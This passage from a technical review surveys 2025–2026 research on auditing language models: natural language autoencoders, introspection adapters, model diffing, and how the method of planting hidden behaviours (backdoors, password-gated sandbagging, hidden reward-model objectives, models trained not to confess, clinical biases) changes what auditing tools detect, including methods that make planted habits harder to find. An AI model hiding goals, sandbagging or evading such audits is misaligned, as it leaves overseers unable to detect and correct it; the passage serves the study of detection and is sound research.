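The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. After training, the pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers start by training both parts on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting far from the style of those summaries. In some early runs without this initial training, the verbalizer's text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

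They tested the method on the Claude 3.5 Haiku model from the 2025 auditing game. Agents with an autoencoder could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, whereas the human team without that access had failed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions included the fictional Oxford study from the model's training documents, although the autoencoder's training text contained none of them.

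This is some evidence that the tool can recover a training influence, since the descriptions revealed what the documents said. They did not show that the documents caused the behaviour, which the trainers already knew. There are also reasons to expect less from it in an ordinary audit:

- The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.
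- The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have recalled the documents itself instead of reading them from the activation.
- Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.
- The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The tool's descriptions of the model's current state mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses had not. They found such examples, but do not report retraining the model without them to test whether the examples caused the behavior.

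### Invented detail

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific ones. A description might correctly identify a passage's subject as a Korean dynasty but name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. In their Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

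Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on two open-weight models and on the fully open Apertus 1.5. They found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They measured usefulness separately from accuracy, by having a language model answer questions about a text after reading only the description of an activation. They compared these answers with those it gave after reading the description of a similar text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". However, the right description became a better guide to the answer during the first few hundred training steps.

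| Autoencoder for | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | 82.7% | 76.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% |

Some unsupported claims may correctly describe something the model inferred, but others are clearly wrong. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained three different wrong names.

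The reward may be part of the problem. When all activations have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve from a description $z$ is

$$2-2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\rVert$$

which depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but east and west still average to zero, so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims. It still doesn't reward accuracy directly.

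Ordinary text makes it hard to say what an activation contains. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoided this by building a synthetic sandbox, in which small models read stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became:

$$\Delta r(c)=r(z)-r(z_{\neg c})$$

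Here $r$ is the quality of the reconstruction and $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ replaced by a false alternative, or by another value if $c$ was already false. A large drop means the reconstructor relies on the claim.

In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false claims. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which a wrong word reliably stood for something else. One code used a slot that the model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained its value. When Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it.

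Only about 2% of the specific claims from the released Qwen autoencoder detectably affected the reconstruction, which seemed to depend mostly on the general subject. The real share may be much higher, because a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the audited model itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the sandbox, this removed the codes. With this training on Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer stated about 45% of the chosen facts correctly, up from nearly zero. A developer could do this during training, but an outside auditor who did it would change the model they were supposed to examine.

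The summaries used to start training also affect how many of an autoencoder's statements are plausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a Qwen autoencoder started on deliberately implausible summaries, such as one calling a baking recipe a passage about dogs. Its reconstruction accuracy was nearly the same as with normal summaries, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. With normal starting summaries, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

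### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that results like these follow from the method's basic test, which is rebuilding an activation from text. The reconstructor needs enough information to tell the activation apart from others, and a text can supply that while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts early evidence of this from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

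Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with intervention. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention could have shown that the model wasn't using the Texas feature to find the capital, if that explanation had been wrong.

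Autoencoders can also be used to change a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description of an activation in a half-written couplet. They rebuilt activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half of attempts, the rhyme changed to match the edited description. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 ignored a request for an odd number when its instructions contained code that rewarded even ones. Editing the descriptions of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised made it give odd numbers more often.

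Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may just have inserted new content, as adding a sentence to the prompt would. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for what it contains. Šekrst and Geld are more critical of the announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes turning "Claude's thoughts" into text.

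Their argument about what a good reconstruction proves is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the descriptions are useful. Other tests can measure usefulness, as the auditing game did.

### Auditing tests from November 2026

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built several such tests for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In the first, the model had to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, under almost all of 32 ways of asking. The activations therefore held information that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the autoencoder.

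The second test is about why the model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. If removing the last square changed Qwen's answer, the mark had influenced it. A language model tried to determine from the description alone whether the mark had influenced the answer. Its accuracy rose early in the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving, whatever changes the researchers made to the method. This fits the CHIVE result, where autoencoders did not help predict the effect of editing a prompt.

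In the third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Descriptions sometimes referred to "mock license records", for instance. Scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

Every score improved over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the autoencoder got better at revealing secret words but worse at identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. More training can therefore make an autoencoder less useful for a particular audit even as it reconstructs activations better. Training for 50 more steps with a reward for true claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying that reward throughout training made them vague.

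### Introspection adapters

Autoencoders and oracles read activations from particular prompts. The adapters that Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Introspection Adapters* work on the whole model. The researchers start from a model $M$, fine-tune many versions $M\oplus\Delta_i$ with known behaviours, and train a single LoRA addition $A$ that makes each version describe its own behaviour:

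$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question such as whether the model has any unusual habits, and $y$ is the correct description. Only $A$ changes during this training. A round of DPO then trains the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than inaccurate ones.

The full training set has 682 model organisms:

| Category | Models | Example |
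|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Harmful behaviour among distractions | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
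| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers mathematics correctly only with a password |

For AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter trained on all but the last two categories. An investigator agent with this adapter found the planted behaviour in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller, because scaffolded text completion scored 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results. When asked directly, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour at least once. This standard is generous, because a model could meet it with one correct report among many false ones.

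The adapter was also partly successful on models unlike those in its training set:

- **Encrypted requests.** Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. It never mentioned the ciphers, whose names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write.
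- **The auditing game.** The Llama version of the model admitted to 16 of its 52 reward-model biases, compared with two without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to please reward models.
- **Sandbagging.** On the two models from Taylor and colleagues' game, a version of the adapter trained on sandbagging reported some form of it in 33.0% of answers. It did the same in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

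In each case, the adapter described at most what the model had learned to do in training. The answers the adapter was trained on describe behaviours but never the data that produced them, so there is little reason to expect it to identify what in training caused a behaviour.

The method works better on models that resemble the training set. With Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on new behaviours of the same kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. Adding the harmless roles to the training data for one set of Llama adapters reduced correct reports of AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapters became biased towards harmless answers.

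Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter raises many false alarms, often reporting behaviours from its training set that the original model does not have. It is also less reliable at reporting behaviours the model had before the adapter was trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, it reported correctly 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added the behaviour after training the adapter, but 8% and 10% when the starting model already had it. The lower rates are more relevant to an auditor who has a finished assistant and no clean earlier version, because any behaviour of interest would already be present when the adapter is trained.

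The adapter may mostly bring out knowledge that the model already has. A much smaller addition to a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance on Qwen3-14B. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, an outside test, steered models towards the role of a spy with a vector made from unrelated prompts. This matched the adapter's detection rate on the models tested. Starting the adapter's answer with misleading words also made it report behaviours that the model did not have. The original Llama was misled in a similar way, so the weakness existed before the adapter was added.

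### Averaging models to train a better introspector

An introspector can also do well on its training models by memorising them. In *WaXup*, Google DeepMind researchers trained an introspector on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' Qwen3-14B organisms. By step 300, it had trained on each organism about 18 times and learned their descriptions almost perfectly. Its results on AuditBench then began to decline.

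Their remedy is to create new training models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

$$\tilde\theta=\lambda\theta_i+(1-\lambda)\theta_j$$

The mixed model should show some of both behaviours, so a language model combines the two descriptions into one target. This doesn't require fine-tuning any more organisms. When mixed models made up 75% of the training examples, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 31% relative to the original method, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. These figures count individual answers, so they are not comparable with the 59% success rate of an agent that can make ten guesses.

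The improvement was largest, at 7.3 points, for models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO not to confess. It was only 0.36 points for models trained on synthetic documents and with KTO, where even the original introspector hardly helped. Some scores may be low because of the models themselves, since several of these Qwen models failed Kane and colleagues' check for whether they show their planted behaviour.

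Averaging also improved results in a test on ordinary language tasks, such as translation. But every task in that test had a description in the training set, so the introspector only had to recognise a known task in a newly trained model. Averaging can't add a behaviour that none of the original models has. The researchers expect larger changes in training method, such as from SFT to reinforcement learning, to remain difficult.

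## How the method of planting changes the result

AuditBench planted each behaviour once with demonstrations and once with documents, and the best tool did far better on the models trained on documents. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how researchers trained the models, and some training methods make the auditor's task very easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that fine-tuning a model on a single subject often leaves a trace that an auditor can read without bringing out the planted behaviour.

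### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Both models read 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five token positions $j$, the researchers average the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right]$$

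If fine-tuning had changed only how the model talks about baking, this average should reveal little about baking. To find out what it does reveal, the researchers turn it into words in two main ways:

- Patchscope inserts the average into the model at the end of a prompt that repeats one word after another. The model continues the pattern by naming a word that the inserted activation resembles.
- Steering adds the average to the model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

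Training on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats, and when steered, it wrote a barista joke about "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six to keep a word secret, and one to express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope, logit lens and steering results and could send five prompts to both the organism and the model it was based on. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but without those results did so for 39%, and an agent with the results but no prompts did so for 82%. When graded on finer details,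 the best agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of organisms.

The agent did about as well when the researchers compared organisms with the pretrained base model, so the trace stood out even when the difference also included all of the ordinary chat training. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no readable trace. A narrowly trained organism is therefore an easy test for model diffing, because the tool can succeed by detecting a bias that normal post-training hardly produces.

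Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict them better by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{original}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

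Replacing activations along the bias direction made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the bias had been helping with those predictions. The replacement made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The Gemma result was unclear because replacing activations along unrelated directions also disrupted that model.

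The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the subject. But mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, with the largest effect in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, and warn that other artefacts may remain.

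### Integrated planting at matched expression rates

A weakly planted behaviour is harder to find regardless of the planting method, so a fair comparison of methods requires models that show the behaviour equally often. Szablewski and colleagues made such a set of models from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They chose three harmless behaviours to plant: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

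For integrated planting, they started from OLMo's SFT checkpoint, changed a small part of its 378,301 preference pairs and reran the DPO stage. The aim was to approximate what the original data would have looked like if it had happened to encourage the habit. They changed the data differently for each habit:

- For Italian food, they had a language model rewrite preferred responses in existing pairs about food.
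- For submarines, they added pairs from other preference datasets, with a submarine worked into the preferred response.
- For cakes, they generated new pairs in which the two responses differ only in one false fact.

They also tried swapping the labels of pairs in which only the rejected response showed the habit. They gave this up because it works only for habits already in the data, and because swapping a pair that trains the model to be safe, for example, would instead train it to be unsafe.

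The six post-hoc recipes start from the finished DPO checkpoint. Each uses preference pairs, demonstrations or synthetic documents, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. All the models were fully fine-tuned, so LoRA can't explain the results.

Post-hoc planting uses much more concentrated training. For the Italian food habit, the integrated model trained on about 4,500 altered pairs scattered among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. One post-hoc model expressed the habit about as often after training on 256 pairs, half of them unrelated to the habit, at ten times the learning rate.

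The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data to match the expression rates. They then tested each finished model on 435 new prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer showed the habit.

| Habit | Altered share of preference data | Original OLMo | Integrated | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 2.4% | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Italian food | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
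| Submarines | 1.8% | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9% to 77.5% |

Nearly all the post-hoc models came within six percentage points of the integrated one. The exceptions were the document-trained cake models, which showed the habit slightly less. On unrelated prompts, none of the models in the table showed its habit more than 1% of the time.

As a further check, a language model that had not been told the habit tried to guess it from the organisms' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It had moderate success with the document-trained submarine models, so Szablewski and colleagues left those out of the main comparison, and the submarine row therefore covers only four post-hoc recipes.

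Two of the three habits, cake and Italian food, are weak by the standard Kane and colleagues used for AuditBench, where a model had to show a behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts. A low score on the models with these habits may therefore be weak evidence of how a tool would do on a more pronounced behaviour. Comparing recipes is still informative, because all the models for a given habit share this weakness.

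### How much scores varied between recipes

The researchers tried activation oracles, activation steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which adapts the logit lens to account for how a model's representations change between layers. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between an organism and the checkpoint before DPO. Since every organism had gone through DPO, with or without altered data, these differences all included DPO's effects.

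The logit lens gives the clearest figures. For the submarine models, the table shows the probability the lens assigned to words related to the habit in the final layer.

| Recipe | Expression rate | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% |
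| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The models mention submarines about equally often, yet the highest logit lens reading is 20 times the lowest. A developer who tested the logit lens only on the last model would conclude that it works very well. The ranking also changes from one habit to another. For Italian food, the demonstration-trained models have readings of about 0.1% at most.

The integrated model had roughly the lowest or second-lowest score for every habit with activation oracles and steering. This also held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma's training data is not public, so they first had to add OLMo's DPO stage to the model. The rest of the ranking of recipes often differed between Gemma and OLMo.

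Szablewski and colleagues mention one exception to the low scores of integrated models. With the logit lens on Italian food, the integrated model had the highest reading, 2.4%. This is weak evidence of an exception, because the reading comes from the middle layer, where they found all the Italian food results to be at or below the noise floor, the level a tool reaches when its output is judged against the wrong habit.

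The source of the data also mattered. When the researchers remade several submarine models using only generated pairs, the logit lens and steering results were generally worse than for the models based on existing datasets, although expression rates were similar. They did not establish which property of the data caused the difference.

Sparse autoencoders did too poorly to be included in the main comparison. The researchers tested them on 12 Gemma organisms, using prompts unrelated to the habits. Only one organism scored above the noise floor, by a small margin.

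### Distilled organisms

Integrated planting requires the original training data and a rerun of a training stage, which took about four hours on four high-end GPUs even for this small model. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a less demanding method, in which a teacher organism answers prompts related to its habit and a student model learns to reproduce the answers. OLMo teachers trained Gemma students and Gemma teachers trained OLMo students, which was meant to prevent subliminal learning through hidden patterns in the answers.

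The researchers again matched expression rates, this time between student and teacher. The table gives the average share of correct identifications with the activation oracle.

| Organisms | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO organisms | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
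| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

So a student of a post-hoc DPO teacher is about as hard for the oracle as an integrated organism, and researchers can make such a student without the developer's training data. The researchers tested the other three tools on fewer students and found similar trends.

One possible explanation is that the data for post-hoc planting has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model. A student learns the habit only from the teacher's normal writing, not from that data. However, distillation alone does not always make a habit hard to find. The oracle scored particularly well on students whose teacher had been instructed rather than trained to show the habit. Those results are hard to interpret because the instructed teachers and some of their students also showed the habit on unrelated prompts.

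A distilled student is also less useful than an integrated organism for testing claims about training data. The cause of its behavior is known, but that cause is a small, separate dataset of a teacher's answers. In an integrated organism, an attribution method would have to find the altered examples among hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs from a real training stage.

### Mixing, data order and access to a reference model

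Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the organisms harder to audit, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. Logit lens scores showed a moderate tendency to fall after mixing.

The two studies may disagree partly because only one matched expression rates. Minder and colleagues added web text without changing the number of planted documents, which weakened the planted facts in some models. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the mixed and unmixed models showed the habit about equally often. For the cake facts, post-hoc DPO took 13,504 examples with mixing and 2,688 without, so the mixed model saw more than twice as many examples of the habit. Some of the benefit that Minder and colleagues attributed to mixing could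 therefore have come from weaker planting. But the studies also used different habits and training data, and nobody has repeated the earlier experiment with matched rates.

The order of the training examples made little difference. The researchers trained each type of cake model with three different orders and got similar scores. A few scores varied more, but still much less than they did between recipes. The differences between recipes are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run. However, the cake facts were generally hard for the tools to find, which left little room for scores to vary, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the other habits.

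Access to a reference model mattered far more. When the logit lens read the submarine models' activations after subtracting those of the earlier checkpoint, the probability on related words in the final layer was 68.7% for the unmixed demonstrations. Without the subtraction, it was about 0.001% or less for all five recipes. The oracle's scores for Italian food varied widely between recipes when it read activation differences, but were roughly the same for every recipe when it read the organism alone.

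The choice of reference can also change the result. The researchers repeated the tests using a model trained with ordinary DPO as the reference, instead of the checkpoint from before DPO. Oracle and steering results were often similar, but logit lens results differed widely. An auditor of a closed model usually has no earlier version to subtract, so the scores without a reference are closer to what these tools would achieve on such a model.

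### Whether an organism still works as a model

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, called for more natural organisms. Wang and colleagues cite it as reporting that many released organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. They propose three criteria that an organism should meet:

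- **It has the behaviour.** The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **It keeps its general abilities.** Wang and colleagues measure knowledge with MMLU and conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to chat questions. For specialised organisms, they add a test of the specialty.
- **Its output looks natural.** A judge tries to tell the organism's reasoning on school mathematics from the original model's. If the judge is right in a share $d$ of cases, the score is $\min(2(1-d),\,1)$, which is 1 when the judge does no better than guessing. The researchers also run Minder and colleagues' method and count how many of the words it produces give away the training subject.

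A review of 11 earlier papers on model organisms found that all had measured how often the planted behaviour appears, but none had fully measured general chat ability.

Wang and colleagues then applied the criteria to 80 Pando models that decide whether to buy a car and give no explanation. The original models, trained with SFT, had 85.7% of the base model's MT-Bench score, and their reasoning scored only 0.47 for naturalness. Retraining with DPO on the same decision rules recovered much of what was lost and kept the models at least 95% accurate on their rules. With one-level rules, for example, the judge identified the original model's reasoning in 77.5% of cases and the retrained model's in 53.0%.

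The researchers used the retrained models to test whether an organism's general condition affects the tools. For each pair of models, they compared the change in validation scores with the change in how well an agent recovered the rule. With the logit lens, the change in validation scores explained 25% of the variation in the change in recovery, beyond what the depth of the tree explained. MMLU and MT-Bench both contributed positively. Of the other eight methods, only circuit tracing showed a significant relationship after correction for multiple tests, and that result depended on individual models.

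Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids mistaking the effect of a simple rule for an effect of the model's general ability. Across the original 80 models, agents tended to do better on those with higher MMLU and MT-Bench scores, whatever tool they used. This was true even of the agent that saw only ten correct decisions and had no other contact with the model, so the model's general ability could not have affected that agent's score. The correlations arose because some trees with several levels reduce to a single condition, such as whether the car is used. Such a rule is easier for an agent to recover, and a model trained to follow it loses less of its general ability. When Wang and colleagues controlled for this, none of the correlations remained significant.

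### The correlation of 0.76

Wang and colleagues also tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo organisms. Organisms with higher MMLU scores gave better logit lens readings, with a rank correlation of 0.76 after adjusting for the habit. The correlation was 0.61 for MT-Bench and 0.58 for natural reasoning. So the logit lens seemed to reveal the habit better in organisms that were more like the original model.

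This result holds only when the logit lens is applied to the organism alone. When the lens was applied to differences from a reference model, the correlation with MMLU was 0.16. For activation oracles, it was −0.08 with a reference model and −0.31 without one. None of these three correlations is distinguishable from zero.

Most of the correlation also comes from the difference between organisms trained with DPO and those trained on demonstrations or documents. The DPO organisms kept more of their abilities and had better logit lens readings. After adjusting for the habit, a randomly chosen DPO organism has a higher reading than a randomly chosen organism from the other group 96% of the time. With only 19 organisms, it is hard to tell whether preserved ability makes a habit easier to read or whether DPO causes both separately.

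The readings may be too small to mean much. In Szablewski and colleagues' measurements, the logit lens without a reference never put more than 0.1% of the probability on related words, and its largest readings came from the middle layer, where they were no higher than the noise floor. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurements with a different judge, so their values may differ. But a strong correlation between ability and a very faint signal does not mean that an auditor could find the habit.

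### The clinical suite

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One set of models diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another chooses aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and a third chooses a low dose when the patient is Asian. They trained each model on 1,500 questions about patients in the group that triggers the bias and 500 about patients in a different group. The training covered only which answer to choose, so it did not teach the models the reasoning they give when asked to think step by step.

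The researchers trained 288 models with SFT or DPO, with and without ordinary chat data. They then moved the DPO models that had no chat data part of the way back to the original by averaging the weights:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}}+q\,W_{\text{target}}$$

Here $W_{\text{target}}$ is the model with the planted bias. For a LoRA model, $W_{\text{target}}=W_{\text{base}}+BA$, so the average is $W_{\text{base}}+q\,BA$. Merging therefore scales down the added part, $BA$, and a developer can try different values of $q$ without more training.

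Only 163 of the 603 resulting models counted as successful, meaning they showed their bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. The last two columns of the table are averages over the successful models with the age bias. A value of 1 means no measurable difference from the original Llama.

| Recipe | Models that met the behaviour criterion, all biases | Medical accuracy | Natural reasoning |
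|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24 of 72 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SFT with chat data | 13 of 72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 34 of 72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| DPO with chat data | 34 of 72 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| DPO, merged towards the original | 58 of 315 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

DPO preserved medical accuracy better than SFT for all three biases. The version used here has an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Without that term, DPO failed to plant the race bias in any of six settings, and 70% of the responses contained no readable answer. The researchers suspected that DPO does less damage because it penalises drifting from the starting model. But adding such a penalty to SFT did not measurably improve the validation scores.

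Mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of that data. When the chat data came from OLMo 3's post-training, for instance, 11.1% of the DPO models' mathematics answers contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the original Llama's. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data by default, which conflicts with Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Mixing could do little to help the clinical models, because their activations barely revealed the training subject even without it. The activations of some false-fact models trained on synthetic documents do reveal the subject, so the right choice may depend on which artefact a model organism has.

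Merging gave the best combined validation score for each bias, though the gain over plain DPO was small, at most 0.012 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one age-bias model, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, but at 0.6 and below the bias no longer appeared often enough to meet the criterion. Merging is therefore useful for adjusting an organism that already works well, but a developer has to measure the behaviour again afterwards.

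### Auditing the clinical models

An agent based on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 then audited all 163 successful models. For each model, the agent received ten of the model's answers and could question it for up to 15 turns. In some audits, the agent also had a white-box tool. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

The main reason appears to be how openly the models stated their bias. When a model gave the biased answer, its reasoning mentioned the patient's race in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%. Across all the models, the rate of such mentions correlated at 0.79 with the agent's success without white-box tools.

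Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders all helped the agent with the race bias. With the age bias, honesty steering made the results worse. In one case, a steered answer mentioned lithium, although the patient was taking a different drug. The agent then suspected a bias towards lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age. The agent's effort may also have limited the results, since it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no white-box tool.

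Wang and colleagues conclude that validation scores predict how easily an auditor finds a bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Without the agent, models with the race bias tended to produce more relevant words under the Jacobian lens when their medical accuracy was higher (a correlation of 0.49). Models with the sex bias tended to produce fewer when their chat ability was better (−0.40). Only one of 60 correlations with the agent's success was significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was negative. An organism's general condition may affect an audit, but a developer can't predict the direction from these results.

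### Whether realistic organisms are harder to audit

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how the planting method affects auditing. Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistic training method produced some of the hardest organisms to audit, while Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on organisms that stayed close to the original model.

The teams' results differ mostly because their tools work differently. Integrated planting made habits harder to find for tools that compare two models, probably because the habit is a small part of everything that DPO changed. Wang and colleagues' correlation concerns a tool that reads one model by itself, and a badly damaged model may give such a tool less information. The difference does not come from one team having more realistic organisms, because the integrated models do well by both standards. In Wang and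 colleagues' tests, these models all scored slightly above the original OLMo on MMLU and had about the same MT-Bench scores, yet the activation oracle rarely identified their habits.

Difficulty in auditing a model is also not evidence that the model is realistic. Distilled students are hard to audit, but Szablewski and colleagues checked only that the students' answers were coherent, not what other abilities the students had lost. Neither study compares its planted habits with similar habits that arose without planting. The studies show that scores change with the method of planting, but not which method gives the scores that an auditor should expect on an ordinary model.

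The strongest evidence on integrated planting comes from 1-billion-parameter models that were given harmless habits in a single training stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect a habit planted in an earlier stage, such as pretraining, to be even harder to detect because more of the model's later learning would build on it, but they did not test this. The clinical models are larger and have harmful biases, but Wang and colleagues planted them all after the original training had finished.

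## Published auditing claims that have not been tested

Developers publish most of their auditing claims in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, which assess how dangerous a model is. Many of the most specific claims are Anthropic's, because it reports on its models' goals and internal states as well as their behaviour. Nobody knows in advance what faults an ordinary model has, so the best tests of these claims use models with known faults. Each test covers only part of what the developer claims.

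### Claims that a model has no hidden goals

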